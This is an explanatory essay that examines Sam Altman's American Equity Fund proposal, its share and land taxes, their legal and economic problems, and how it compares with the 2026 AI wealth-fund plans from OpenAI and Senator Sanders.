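# Sam Altman's "Moore's Law for Everything" and the American Equity Fund

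## What Altman argued, and where the idea came from

The American Equity Fund is a proposed national fund that would pay every adult US citizen a yearly sum in dollars and company shares. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, put it forward in March 2021 in an essay called *Moore's Law for Everything*. Two annual taxes of 2.5% would finance the fund. Large companies would pay one in their own shares, based on their market value (the price of all their shares added together), and the other would apply to the value of privately held land. Altman wanted every citizen to be an owner because he expected artificial intelligence to lower the price of labour and make ownership valuable.

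Altman had proposed the idea before the essay, in *American Equity*, a November 2017 blog post written when he was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. Every adult citizen would get an annual share of GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year. Payments would start at a few hundred dollars per citizen and rise to a total of 10–20% of GDP by the time GDP per head had doubled. Quartz, which reported on the post, put existing US social spending at about 19% of GDP, roughly the top of Altman's range.

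Altman took his model from the joint-stock company, whose shareholders have a reason to work together. He also pointed to the Homestead Acts, which gave government land to settlers, and argued that money and ideas now play the role that farmland once did. He was vague about funding. In a footnote, he suggested taxing capital and labour at the same rates and eventually replacing some aid programmes, but he gave no figures for either. Quartz compared the plan to Norway's oil fund and Alaska's Permanent Fund, but both are based on natural resources, and Altman's plan had no asset behind it. The "equity" in the title was also a metaphor, because citizens would have had a claim on national income without owning any particular asset.

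By 2021 Altman had identified assets to tax and real shares to distribute. He kept the earlier post's slogan of a floor for everyone and a ceiling for no one. He also repeated a concern from the end of that post, that redistribution achieves little while housing, education and health care stay so expensive.

### The argument of the 2021 essay

Altman first argued that once software can do the work that people now do, the price of many kinds of labour will fall toward zero. Goods and services will then get cheaper too, because labour is a large part of the cost of most things, at many stages of the supply chain. He gave the example of a house that robots build on land you already own, from materials they mine and refine on site with solar power. The house would cost roughly as much as renting the robots, and robots built by other robots would rent for very little.

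Falling labour costs help buyers but hurt people who live by selling their work. Altman wrote that power would shift from labour to capital, and he expected most of the new wealth to be held in companies, particularly those that use AI, and in land, because its supply is fixed. Governments have traditionally tackled inequality by taxing higher incomes at higher rates. Altman thought this had worked badly and would work much worse in future, when people would still have jobs but many of those jobs would create little economic value. He therefore proposed that the state tax companies and land, and use the proceeds to make every citizen an owner. On his assumptions, each adult would receive about $13,500 a year after a decade.

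The argument depends a good deal on falling prices. Altman wrote that redistribution alone won't work if housing, health care and higher education keep getting more expensive, and he counted on cheaper goods so that the yearly payment would buy more. But cheap goods are harder to reconcile with rich owners than Altman implies. If competition forces companies to pass every saving on to their customers, profits collapse along with prices, leaving little company value to tax.

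Altman was asked about a version of this problem at a public seminar in early 2022. GovAI, which researches AI governance, hosted the seminar and published the transcript as *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia and GovAI's economics lead, chaired it. The other guest was William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and co-director of the Tax Policy Center. Near the end, an audience member, Andrew Trask, asked whether a fully automated company would charge for its products at all. Altman, who had a minute to answer, replied that people will still pay more than the cost of materials and labour for status, exclusivity and beautiful engineering. He may well be right, but then the fund would draw much of its money from goods whose prices do not fall to cost.

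Housing raises a similar difficulty. In Altman's example, robots build a house on land the buyer already owns, but most buyers own none. Elsewhere in the essay, he assumed that American land would roughly double in value in ten years. The price of a home could not halve every two years over that period unless land were a trivial part of it.

### Moore's law and the price of everything else

Moore's law takes its name from Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel. In Altman's wording, chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years, for decades. Put as a price, that is

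price after *t* years = starting price × 2^(−*t*/2)

which comes to a fall of about 29% a year, and leaves about 3% of the original price after ten years. "For everything" extends this from chips to housing, education, food and clothing. Altman asked readers to imagine all of them halving in price every two years, for decades.

At the seminar he described a narrower version, in which the cost of *intelligence* halves every two years or 18 months. The cost has already fallen faster than that. In *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. As evidence, he cited the price per token (the fragment of text by which AI companies charge), which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

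But making an input cheaper lowers a product's price only in proportion to that input's share of the cost. If thinking makes up 30% of the cost of a surgical operation, making it free cuts the bill by 30%, once. The price can keep halving only if the costs of the building, equipment, energy and nursing all keep halving too.

The table shows how far this has got. It compares the October 2026 figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) with the bureau's figures for March 2021, the month of the essay. The tuition figures come from US Inflation Calculator (2026), a website that reproduces the bureau's series. "Shelter" mainly covers rents and what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes.

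| Index (1982–84 = 100) | March 2021 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 264.9 | 337.5 | +27.4% |
| Shelter | 330.1 | 432.7 | +31.1% |
| Food | 271.8 | 352.4 | +29.6% |
| Clothing | 120.7 | 138.4 | +14.7% |
| Medical care | 524.7 | 595.5 | +13.5% |
| College tuition and fees | 877.5 | 1,004.6 | +14.5% |

If prices had halved every two years from the date of the essay, each of these lines would show a fall of about 86%. Altman didn't say when the halving would start, so the figures don't disprove his prediction, but it had not begun after five and a half years, while AI itself became cheaper much faster than chips ever did. The bureau's communication index, which covers phone and internet services and computing equipment, did fall by 2.2%.

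Surprisingly, the prices of medical care and college rose only about half as fast as prices in general, so both became roughly 10% cheaper relative to everything else. It would be rash to credit AI, because tuition was already rising slowly before ChatGPT existed, by an average of 1.4% in 2020 and 0.9% in 2021. In the year to September 2026 it rose 4.0%, faster than general inflation at 3.7%. Evidence on how much AI saves universities is also thin. Verykios (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cost Reduction in Public Higher Education*, searched two research databases and found 241 records, of which only 21 were empirical studies that met the criteria for review. Those studies report savings, for instance from automating administrative work, but a university that saves on administration may not lower its fees.

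At the seminar, Korinek raised the cost disease, described by the economist William Baumol, which has long given economists a reason to doubt that services will get cheaper the way chips have. When factories become more productive, they can pay higher wages. Barbers and teachers could leave for those wages, so their pay must rise too, even though a barber cuts no more hair in an hour than before. Haircuts and schooling therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Gale replied that haircut technology has probably not changed in 300 years, and he found it hard to see its productivity doubling every couple of years. He expected health care and education to lag behind computing as well, because they also need a lot of labour and human contact.

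Gale thought Altman could claim victory if productivity doubled every four years in half of the economy, a looser standard than the title implies. Even that would mean overall productivity growth of more than 9% a year. Output per hour grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). At that pace, productivity takes about 33 years to double.

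Altman has a partial answer to the cost-disease objection, though he did not spell it out. Cost disease is driven by rising wages in the rest of the economy. If AI pushes wages down in offices and factories, barbers have no better-paid work to leave for, so their wages and the price of a haircut stay low. Software could also do the work itself. Altman imagines AI doctors that diagnose better than any human and AI teachers that can tell exactly what a student doesn't understand. How much of medicine and teaching software could take over depends on what patients and students will accept. Altman told the seminar that people will still want contact with other humans and will value things made by hand. Gale's objection still holds wherever people insist on a human, because the price has to include that person's time.

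### Where the income goes

The premise that income moves from workers to owners has fared better. Labour's share of US income fell to its lowest recorded level in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) used a different measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, and reported that 2026 was on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

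AI cannot explain most of the fall in labour's share of income, because most of it happened before AI chatbots were widely used. Barr, a Federal Reserve official, said in a speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, two decades before Altman wrote. A chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Axios, 2026) puts labour's share of nonfarm business income at 66.2% in late 1960 and mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. The data do not yet show the break with the past that Altman predicted, but the case for a new tax base still holds, since a shrinking wage share weakens a tax on wages whatever the cause.

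Gale agreed with Altman about income tax and gave a better reason than the essay does. Altman had written only that taxing income progressively had not worked very well "for a variety of reasons". Gale explained that the American income tax has been shifting from capital to labour. Payroll tax also falls on labour, so a government that raises more money through the income tax now is mostly taxing work. He called the point exactly right and said that even tax specialists do not understand it well. A government that raised income tax to compensate workers displaced by AI would therefore take much of the money from workers who still had jobs.

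Altman's premises support taxing something other than wages, but that could include consumption as well as companies and land. Gale's own options included a consumption tax paired with a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. He cited a paper of his in which a value-added tax combined with such a payment was more progressive than the income tax. Altman's choice of companies and land therefore needs further argument about where wealth will accumulate and what the state can measure.

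### The forecasts, and how far Altman trusted them

Altman also predicted that within five years, programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice. Within ten years, they would do assembly-line work and perhaps become companions. In the decades after that, they would do almost everything, including making new scientific discoveries.

The five years ended in March 2026, and the first forecast, read literally, had come true. By then anyone with a phone could have a chatbot go through a lease or discuss a set of symptoms. The forecast was easy to meet, since Altman did not predict that the advice would be good enough to replace a lawyer or a doctor, or that either would charge less. According to the bureau, the price of physicians' services rose 8.4% between March 2021 and October 2026, far less than prices in general, while the price of hospital services rose 29.1%.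 Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, and what American doctors charge depends heavily on what Medicare and private insurers agree to pay. No such comparison is possible for lawyers, because the bureau published no figure for legal services in October 2026.

Altman told Korinek that he was not an economist, and still less an expert on public policy. He said his technological predictions should be taken seriously and were perhaps better than average, while "my economic and policy predictions are probably bad". He had meant the policy as a starting point for conversation. The record since 2021 supports that ranking, since the capabilities have arrived on time but there is no sign of cheap housing. But his promise that a modest yearly payment would go a long way relied on the prices of things like homes and hospital stays falling, which is an economic prediction, even though he named it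 after Moore's Law, which is about chips.

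## The two taxes: company shares and land

Altman chose companies and land partly because a government can put a price on them. At the GovAI seminar he said an annual tax on each person's wealth "would be great but is too difficult to administer". Delmotte (2024), in *Beyond the Wealth Tax*, illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary pop star who owns a house, a private business, artworks, music rights, jewellery, some listed shares and empty plots in Los Angeles. Anyone can look up the price of the listed shares. Officials would have to estimate the value of everything else every year, and she could dispute each estimate in court. Altman's plan would tax only her land and the large companies whose shares she holds, not her art or jewellery.

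### The tax on companies

Companies above a market value that Altman did not specify would issue new shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year and give them to the fund. The company would pay no cash, but its existing owners would bear the tax through dilution, which means that their percentage of the company falls when it issues new shares to someone else. A company with a billion shares would have to issue about 25.6 million new ones for the fund to end up with 2.5% of the total. Someone who owned 10% of the company would then own 9.75%.

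The same thing happens every year, so an owner who neither buys nor sells is left with

share of original stake after *n* years = 0.975^*n*

which is about 78% after ten years and half after about 27. The owner can still get richer. Altman assumed that American companies would at least double in value over a decade. If a company's value exactly doubled, the diluted stake would be worth 1.55 times as much as at the start, leaving aside any fall in price when the tax begins.

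Altman preferred a tax on shares to one on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them abroad, and because profits often bear little relation to the share price. *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* (Bunn and Muresianu, 2026) notes that AI companies' shares, for example, have risen dramatically but do not yet reflect taxable profits. Bunn and Muresianu, of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, see no need for a new tax, since investors who sell their shares could owe tax on the gains. But the richest investors often don't sell. *How to Tax the Ultrarich* (Galle, 2026) describes how they borrow against their shares to pay their bills and then leave the shares to heirs, who owe no income tax on the earlier gains. The share tax would reach those owners every year.

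Altman also argued that payment in shares gives companies, investors and citizens the same interest, because everyone who owns a share in Amazon wants its price to rise. This works only while citizens keep their shares, since someone who sells them immediately has no more interest in Amazon's success than someone who received cash.

Less than a month after Altman's essay, the Berkeley economists Saez and Zucman (2021) proposed a much lower tax of the same type in *A Wealth Tax on Corporations' Stock*. Listed companies based in the G20, a group of large economies, would pay 0.2% of their market value each year. Saez and Zucman estimated that this would raise about $180 billion a year, roughly $60 billion of it in the United States. They later extended the proposal to private companies worth more than $1 billion. The table compares the two proposals, using the dilution formula to calculate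 owners' stakes.

| | Altman | Saez and Zucman |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Countries | United States | All of the G20, ideally |
| Form of payment | New shares, or cash for some private companies | Cash or new shares |
| Use of the shares | The fund pays citizens partly in shares | The government sells them |
| Original owner's stake after 10 years | 78% | 98% |
| Original owner's stake after 100 years | 8% | 82% |

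Saez and Zucman describe even their own tax as a slow "socialization" of company ownership. At Altman's rate, a large company's original owners would hold less than half of it within 28 years. Altman did not say who would vote the new shares, which matters a good deal at that rate.

### The tax on land

Landowners would pay the fund 2.5% of the value of their land each year, in dollars. This is a land value tax, which excludes the value of buildings. Henry George, an American political economist, proposed one in the late 1800s. Altman gave George's justification in modern terms, arguing that land gains value from the companies, public transport, restaurants and coffee shops around it. Altman considered it fair for the rest of society to share that value because the landowner didn't do all that work. Another argument for taxing land is efficiency, since people can't respond by producing less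 of it, whereas a tax on buildings discourages construction.

The owner of a $500,000 home whose land is worth $200,000 would pay the fund $5,000 a year, and building an extension would not raise that amount. American homeowners already pay local property tax averaging about 1% of the value of their homes, according to Galle, so this household's property taxes would double.

A company can pay in shares, but a homeowner has to pay the 2.5% land tax in cash. Saez and Zucman think property taxes are so unpopular partly because people with valuable homes and little income struggle to find the money. Altman made no special provision for these homeowners, though by his figures the fund's yearly payment would more than cover the bill in this example.

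Someone would also have to value the land. Altman suggested either powerful federal assessors or the local governments that already value property for their own taxes. Local governments would have a reason to undervalue land, because a county could halve its valuations and double its local tax rate, which would leave its own revenue unchanged while halving what its residents owe the fund. To guard against this, Altman proposed that local taxes use the same valuations as the federal tax, and that every other property in an area be revalued if too many sale prices in a year were far above or below the official figures.

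That rule would catch a county that undervalued whole properties, but a county could get the total right and attribute too much of it to the buildings. Sale prices rarely expose this, because most buyers pay a single price for land and building together. Larson (2015), in *New Estimates of Value of Land of the United States*, a study from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares three ways to separate them:

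- Subtract the cost of rebuilding the structure from the price of the property. This needs little data, but in declining cities many houses sell for far less than they would cost to rebuild, and the method has sometimes produced negative land values.
- Use sales of vacant plots and of buildings that the buyer intends to demolish. These give a direct price for land, but they are scarce near city centres, where land is most expensive.
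- Compare many sales statistically to separate the effect of the plot from that of the house. This can use every sale, but expensive houses tend to stand on expensive land, so the two effects are hard to tell apart.

Larson used the third method for developed land and estimated that all the land in the 48 contiguous states was worth about $23 trillion in 2009, with an error of around 10% either way. The error is likely to be larger for a single plot, which is what a homeowner would be taxed on, because many of the errors on individual plots cancel out in a national total. Wentland, Cornwall and Moulton (2023) found in *For What It's Worth* that machine learning routinely did better than the older statistical approach. But there is still seldom a separate sale price to check the land estimate against.

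Altman conceded that land alone might be too difficult to assess. As a fallback, he proposed taxing land and buildings together at a lower rate. In the example above, a 1% tax on the whole property would raise the same $5,000. But an extension worth $100,000 would cost the owner another $1,000 a year, so the tax would discourage building after all.

### The constitutional problem

A flat national land tax would probably be unconstitutional. The Constitution requires Congress to apportion any "direct" tax among the states by population. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Moore v. United States* (2024) describes direct taxes as those on persons or property. Lawyers have long disagreed about which taxes count as direct, but a tax on each person and a tax on land are the clearest cases. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Direct Taxes Clause*, the court treated only those two as direct for most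 of the nineteenth century.

Altman put privately held land at about $30 trillion, and 2.5% of that is $750 billion, or roughly $2,200 for each of 340 million Americans. Under apportionment, every state would have to raise $2,200 per resident, however much its land was worth. A state with the national average of about $88,000 in private land per resident would need a 2.5% rate. A state with half as much would need 5%, and one with twice as much would need only 1.25%. The higher rate would also depress land prices in the poorer state, so the rate would have to rise again to meet the quota. This is close to the opposite of what George wanted, because owners would pay the lowest rates where society had done most to make land valuable.

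Congress has apportioned land taxes before. In 1813 it divided a $3 million tax on land, houses and slaves among the eighteen states, seven of which paid their quotas themselves, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Is a Wealth Tax Constitutional?* Galle writes that Congress gave up such taxes once it had developed an income tax in 1861. Glogower (2024), in *The Constitutional Limits to the Taxing Power*, calls apportionment "impracticable or impossible for a tax today".

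Galle is more hopeful and suggests that Congress could collect apportioned payments each year, then even out the differences when the owner sells. But he designed this for a tax on gains, and Altman's tax would also fall on land that had not risen in value, including land that a family might not sell for generations. A constitutional amendment would be legally simpler, though not politically easier. Altman already wanted one to set the permitted range of the tax, so that people could not keep voting themselves more money. He didn't mention apportionment, but the same amendment could exempt the land tax from it.

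The share tax has a better chance of being upheld. The Supreme Court upheld an early tax on corporate income as an excise, a tax on the privilege of doing business as a corporation, and Galle expects taxes on wealth held through business entities to be safe. Altman's tax likewise falls on the company, but it is based on market value rather than income, so a court might treat it as a tax on the shareholders' property. In *Pollock* (1895), the Court held that a tax on personal property is a direct tax, and that holding still stands, according to the Heritage Foundation's guide.

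### How far prices would fall

Altman assumed that his taxes would lower the value of land and companies by 15%, and that prices would recover within a few years. He did not explain the figure. The calculation below is not his, and it gives a much larger fall.

An asset's payout yield is the cash it pays its owners in a year, as a percentage of its price. Suppose an asset costs $100 and pays $4 a year, a yield of 4%. A new tax then takes 2.5% of its price every year for ever. If buyers still insist on 4% after tax, the new price *P* must satisfy

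4 − 0.025*P* = 0.04*P*

so *P* is about $61.50, a fall of 38%. For any payout yield *y* and tax rate *t*,

fall in price = *t* / (*y* + *t*)

The formula also works for assets whose payouts grow, as long as the tax doesn't change their growth or the total return that investors demand. A 2.5% tax lowers prices by 56% at a yield of 2% and by 29% at a yield of 6%. Altman's 15% fall would require a yield of about 14%. Saez and Zucman used a yield of 4% when they estimated that their own tax would lower share prices by 5%. At that yield, a tax of about 0.7%, just over a quarter of Altman's rate, would cause a 15% fall.

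The formula leaves out several things that might reduce the tax's effect. Investors might expect a later Congress to repeal the tax. They might also accept lower returns if their other investment options were taxed similarly. Altman hoped that the two taxes would eventually replace most others, and a cut in the tax on profits would leave companies with more to pay out.

He also proposed phasing in the rates so that they reached 2.5% only once GDP had grown by 50%. He noted that growth of that size had taken the US economy 13 years as of 2019. Even if the tax were zero for 13 years and then began at the full rate, an asset yielding 4% would lose about 23% of its price on the day investors became certain of the tax, and its price would fall further as the start date approached.

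If asset values otherwise doubled every ten years, as Altman assumed, they would take a little over two years to recover from a 15% fall and about seven to recover from a 38% fall, but would still be lower than without the tax. Whoever owns the assets when the law passes would bear this loss, because later buyers would pay less and earn their usual return. Saez and Zucman estimate that the 1% of American adults with the highest incomes own about 30% of listed shares. Everyone else who owns listed shares, including through a pension fund, would bear the other 70% or so of the loss on them.

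Altman welcomed a fall in land prices because it would make land more accessible. At a 4% yield, the price of the $200,000 plot would fall to about $123,000, and the yearly tax would fall from $5,000 to about $3,100. But a buyer who borrowed the whole price at 4% would pay about $4,900 in interest and $3,100 in tax each year. The total, $8,000, is the same as the yearly interest on the original price. The lower price would help people who cannot raise a deposit, but it would not reduce the yearly cost of living there.

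### Escaping the share tax

If only listed companies paid the tax, some companies would stay private to avoid it. Altman proposed that private companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue could let the tax build up for a limited number of years and pay it in shares when they went public. Those that stayed private for longer could pay in cash. The revenue threshold would exempt valuable start-ups with low sales, as promising technology companies often have. Cash payment also brings back the valuation problem, because someone has to decide what 2.5% of an unlisted company is worth.

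Saez and Zucman handle this better by setting the threshold by value and letting private companies pay in shares, which the government then sells. Because the companies pay in shares, the government can collect exactly 0.2% of a company even if officials misjudge its value. If a sole owner had no cash and wanted no partners, the government would record a notional stake that grew by 0.2% a year, and collect when the owner sold the business, listed it or issued shares to new investors.

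Companies might also move abroad. To address this, Altman's essay proposed "a simple test" based on the percentage of a company's revenue earned in America. Robert Long, an audience member at the seminar, asked how that would work and what percentage of Alphabet's revenue is American. Altman replied that companies already must report their revenue by region. He hoped that every country would eventually adopt the same rate, but admitted that this was probably "a pipe dream" and that at least one country would invite companies in. William Gale thought the international problems were solvable because the United States already taxes foreign corporations on their American earnings.

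Saez and Zucman had worked out how such a test could operate. If Toyota made 20% of its sales in Germany, Germany could charge it 20% of the normal rate on its whole market value. At Altman's rate, a foreign company with a fifth of its sales in America would owe 0.5% of its worldwide value each year. An American company would gain little by moving its headquarters, because its American sales would still count toward the tax. But if a company's yearly profit were 5% of its market value, and its American sales were as profitable as the rest, the tax would equal half of its American profit. A reader of the online publication Reboot, commenting on a similar plan, predicted that some companies would stop selling in the United States.

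A tax on shares would take more from fast-growing companies, relative to their profit, than from slow-growing ones, although the same reader thought it would favour fast-growing technology companies. This is because the tax is based on market value, and investors pay more for each dollar of a fast-growing company's profit. A mature company valued at 12 times its annual profit would hand over shares worth 30% of that profit, while a company valued at 50 times its profit would hand over shares worth 125%. But start-ups below the threshold would pay nothing, and the tax would be more noticeable in a company that hardly grows. If its value rose by less than about 2.6% a year, the original owners' stake would lose value every year, although they would still collect dividends. Altman wrote that the tax must be much smaller than companies' average growth rate, but that does not protect companies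 that grow more slowly than average.

Gale's main worry was that people would move their money into things the plan does not tax, such as bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. This did not trouble Altman, who said that a yacht won't go up in value or compound, so buying one does not produce runaway wealth. He was willing to give up some fairness for a tax that the government could collect. Galle warns that a French wealth tax covering only publicly traded assets collapsed because of avoidance. But France taxed people, who could avoid the tax by changing what they owned. Under Altman's plan, an investor who sells shares to buy a painting must sell them to someone else, and the company still owes the tax.

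Companies can reduce their taxable value. Money that a company keeps and invests adds to its market value, which the fund taxes every year, while money it pays out to shareholders is no longer part of that value. Suppose shareholders can earn 7% on something untaxed, such as bonds or shares in small companies. A taxed company would have to earn about 9.7% on a new project to match that return, so it would turn down some worthwhile projects. Saez and Zucman point out that their tax would also encourage companies to borrow instead of issuing shares, and they suggest taxing corporate bonds as well. Taxing bonds would address the borrowing but leave the incentive to pay dividends. Altman called the incentive to pay out money "a larger problem" than offshoring and offered no solution.

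## What each citizen would receive, and how later plans compare

### How Altman reached $13,500

Altman estimated in 2021 that American companies had a total market value of about $50 trillion and privately held land about $30 trillion. He assumed that both values would double in ten years, that the new taxes would then reduce them by 15%, and that 250 million adults would share the proceeds. The table repeats his calculation. Its last row replaces his 15% with the 38% fall that a 2.5% tax would cause at a payout yield of 4%.

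| | Companies | Land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| Doubled after ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
| After a 15% fall | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
| Yearly tax at 2.5% | $2.125 trillion | $1.275 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Per adult | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |
| Per adult, after a 38% fall instead | $6,150 | $3,700 | $9,850 |

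Altman put the total at about $13,500. Companies would pay mostly in shares and landowners in dollars, so each adult would get about $425 a month in cash and would have to sell shares to spend more. The larger price fall cuts the payment by more than a quarter. Both totals are slightly too high because Altman counted the value of all companies but meant to tax only those above a certain size.

Doubling in ten years requires growth of 7.2% a year. Share prices have grown faster than that so far. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose by roughly 70% between the month of the essay and the end of 2025, compared with the 39% needed to stay on track. The assumption that land will double in value is weaker. Altman admitted that this would be "somewhat faster than the historical rate", but it may be much faster. Larson's estimate for 2009 was $23 trillion, so Altman's $30 trillion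 implies growth of only about 30% in twelve years. This comparison is rough because the two figures don't cover quite the same land. If land kept growing at that pace, the cash part of the payment would be about $3,200 instead of $5,100.

The $13,500 is in 2031 dollars. If consumer prices keep rising as fast as they have since Altman wrote the essay, that amount will buy about what $8,750 bought then.

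### When the full payment would begin

Altman's phase-in would delay the full 2.5% rates until GDP had grown by 50%. Growing that much in 13 years, the period he gave, requires 3.2% a year, while doing so in ten years requires 4.1%.

This conflicts with how he presented the $13,500. He wrote that the payment could be much higher if AI sped up growth, which implies that citizens would get $13,500 after a decade even without faster growth. But at the old growth rate, the full tax would still be three years away at that point. Altman didn't say how the rates would rise in the meantime. If they rose in step with GDP, they would reach about 1.8% after ten years, and each adult would get about $10,000, even with his 15% price fall.

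The essay also leaves open whether GDP growth includes inflation. The 13-year figure must include it, since real output grew by only about a quarter over that period. If inflation counts, rising prices would bring the full tax closer without making anyone richer. Had Congress passed the law in March 2021, nominal GDP would since have grown enough to trigger the full tax, with about half of that growth coming from inflation and the rest from real growth of roughly 18%.

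Altman wanted small payments to start early so that people could get used to the idea. At the asset values he gave for 2021, each tenth of a percentage point of tax would have funded a payment of about $320 a year to each adult.

### Who would be left out

The fund would pay only citizens over 18, so a couple without children would receive about $27,000 a year, and a single parent with three children half as much. Altman doesn't explain why children are left out. Foreigners living in America would pay the land tax on any home they owned and get nothing back. Altman overlooked their exclusion when he divided the money among all adults in the country. If 20 million of those adults were not citizens, each citizen's payment would rise to about $14,800.

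Citizens could spend the money however they liked, but Altman wanted to stop them from selling their future payments or borrowing against them. Without that rule, a 19-year-old could trade a lifetime of payments for a lump sum.

People in other countries would get nothing, although many of them buy from the American companies that the fund would tax. Jenny Xiao, an audience member at the GovAI seminar, pointed out that many developing countries had caught up by offering cheap labour, which rich countries would no longer need. Altman answered that "we will eventually need a global solution", and that the United States could perhaps try policies first. William Gale expected that, until there was a global solution, resources would flow towards the United States and Europe and the gap with poorer countries would widen.

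Katya Klinova of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, then asked what AI companies could usefully do before any global solution existed. Altman didn't name anything. He had low confidence in his answer, but his instinct was that low-wage countries would benefit most from AI anyway. An American would also receive far less from a worldwide version of the fund. Divided among 8.2 billion people, the $3.4 trillion a year would come to a little over $400 each.

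### The plans of 2026

In April 2026, five years after the essay, OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of proposals it calls "early and exploratory". One is a Public Wealth Fund, which would hold investments for every citizen, including people who own no shares. The fund could invest in a range of long-term assets and pay the returns directly to citizens. This plan is much less definite than Altman's. It gives no size or funding formula, and leaves governments and AI companies to decide together where the first money would come from.

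Like Altman in 2021, OpenAI expects income to shift from wages to profits and capital gains, which would weaken the payroll taxes that pay for Social Security. The paper suggests higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate income and lasting profits from AI, and perhaps a tax on automated labour, but it does not include Altman's taxes on shares and land. Gale had told the seminar that taxing robots was "a really bad idea" because he could not see how to define a robot in a way that excluded washing machines.

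OpenAI has since paid other organisations to work on the details. In August, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 projects, worth $1 million in total plus credits for OpenAI's models. One project will compare public wealth funds with employee ownership and other ways of spreading ownership. The Tax Foundation, where Bunn and Muresianu work, received one of the other grants to study how AI could change the balance between taxes on wages, profits and capital gains. The results are due in 2027.

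Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, made a far more detailed proposal in June. His bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a one-time tax of 50% of a company's shares. It would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres and computing, or advanced robotics. Newer companies would pay when their sales reached that level. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split them off, so that the public would own half of the AI business alone. Altman's share tax would take decades to give the public that large a stake.

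A seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could have more than four. One seat would go to an expert in AI safety, and others to representatives of labour, privacy and public safety. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says the commission would use its votes to block company decisions that hurt Americans.

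Sanders's office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion and to pay out 5% of its value each year. That is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans, children included. According to the summary, the same money could also help pay for health care, education and housing, but cheques of $1,000 would use nearly all of it.

Sanders's plan would give the public 5% of a half stake in AI companies each year, or 2.5% of their value. Altman's plan would give the public almost the same yearly share of the companies it covers. Altman's payment is much larger because he would tax land and nearly all of the stock market, his estimate is for ten years on, and he would divide the money among adults only. The AI companies covered by Sanders's plan are worth about $14 trillion in total.

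Sanders's cheques would be hard to fund because OpenAI, Anthropic and other valuable AI companies make no profit, as Munis (2026) pointed out in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*. Asked about this, Sanders said "We will see what happens", and added that the public could not lose money on shares it had not bought. That is true, but the fund would still need cash for the cheques. If the companies paid no dividends, it would have to sell 5% of its shares every year, and after ten years the public would own about 30% of the companies instead of 50%. The commission would lose voting power at the same rate.

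The third proposal came from Altman. In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5% of the company. According to Tom's Hardware, Altman had raised the idea with President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He wanted other leading AI companies to do the same, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would. He had also met Sanders in June and, Munis reports, told him that the public should own part of AI companies but that he could not support 50%.

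| Plan | Source of the shares | How often | Who would hold them | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund (2021) | A 2.5% tax on large companies, alongside a land tax | Yearly | Citizens | About $13,500 a year per adult citizen, after ten years |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund (April 2026) | Not specified | Not specified | The fund | No amount given |
| Sanders's bill (June 2026) | A 50% tax on large AI companies | Once per company | A federal fund run by a commission | Just over $1,000 a year per person |
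| OpenAI's 5% stake (July 2026) | Gifts from OpenAI and any other AI companies that agree | Once | Undecided | No amount given |

None of the 2026 plans appears to have moved beyond discussion by December. Sanders's bill had no official cosponsors when he introduced it, and Munis thought it unlikely to become law. In late August, IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reported that a congressional study had warned of constitutional challenges. The bill calls its levy an excise tax, which would avoid apportionment, but a court would not have to accept that label. Axios's *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) quoted a person familiar with the talks about the 5% stake, who called them "very preliminary".

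### What 5% of OpenAI is worth

Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). A 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, enough for a one-time payment of roughly $460 to each of the United States' approximately 135 million households. If a fund instead kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value each year, as Sanders proposes for his, each household would get about $23 a year.

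The stake would be worth more if other companies joined in. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5%, the fund would start with about $700 billion and could pay each person around $100 a year, a tenth of what Sanders promises.

The 5% gift equals two years of the share tax Altman recommended in 2021. At the full rate, OpenAI would now owe shares worth about $31 billion a year, more than 60% of its annual revenue of about $50 billion.

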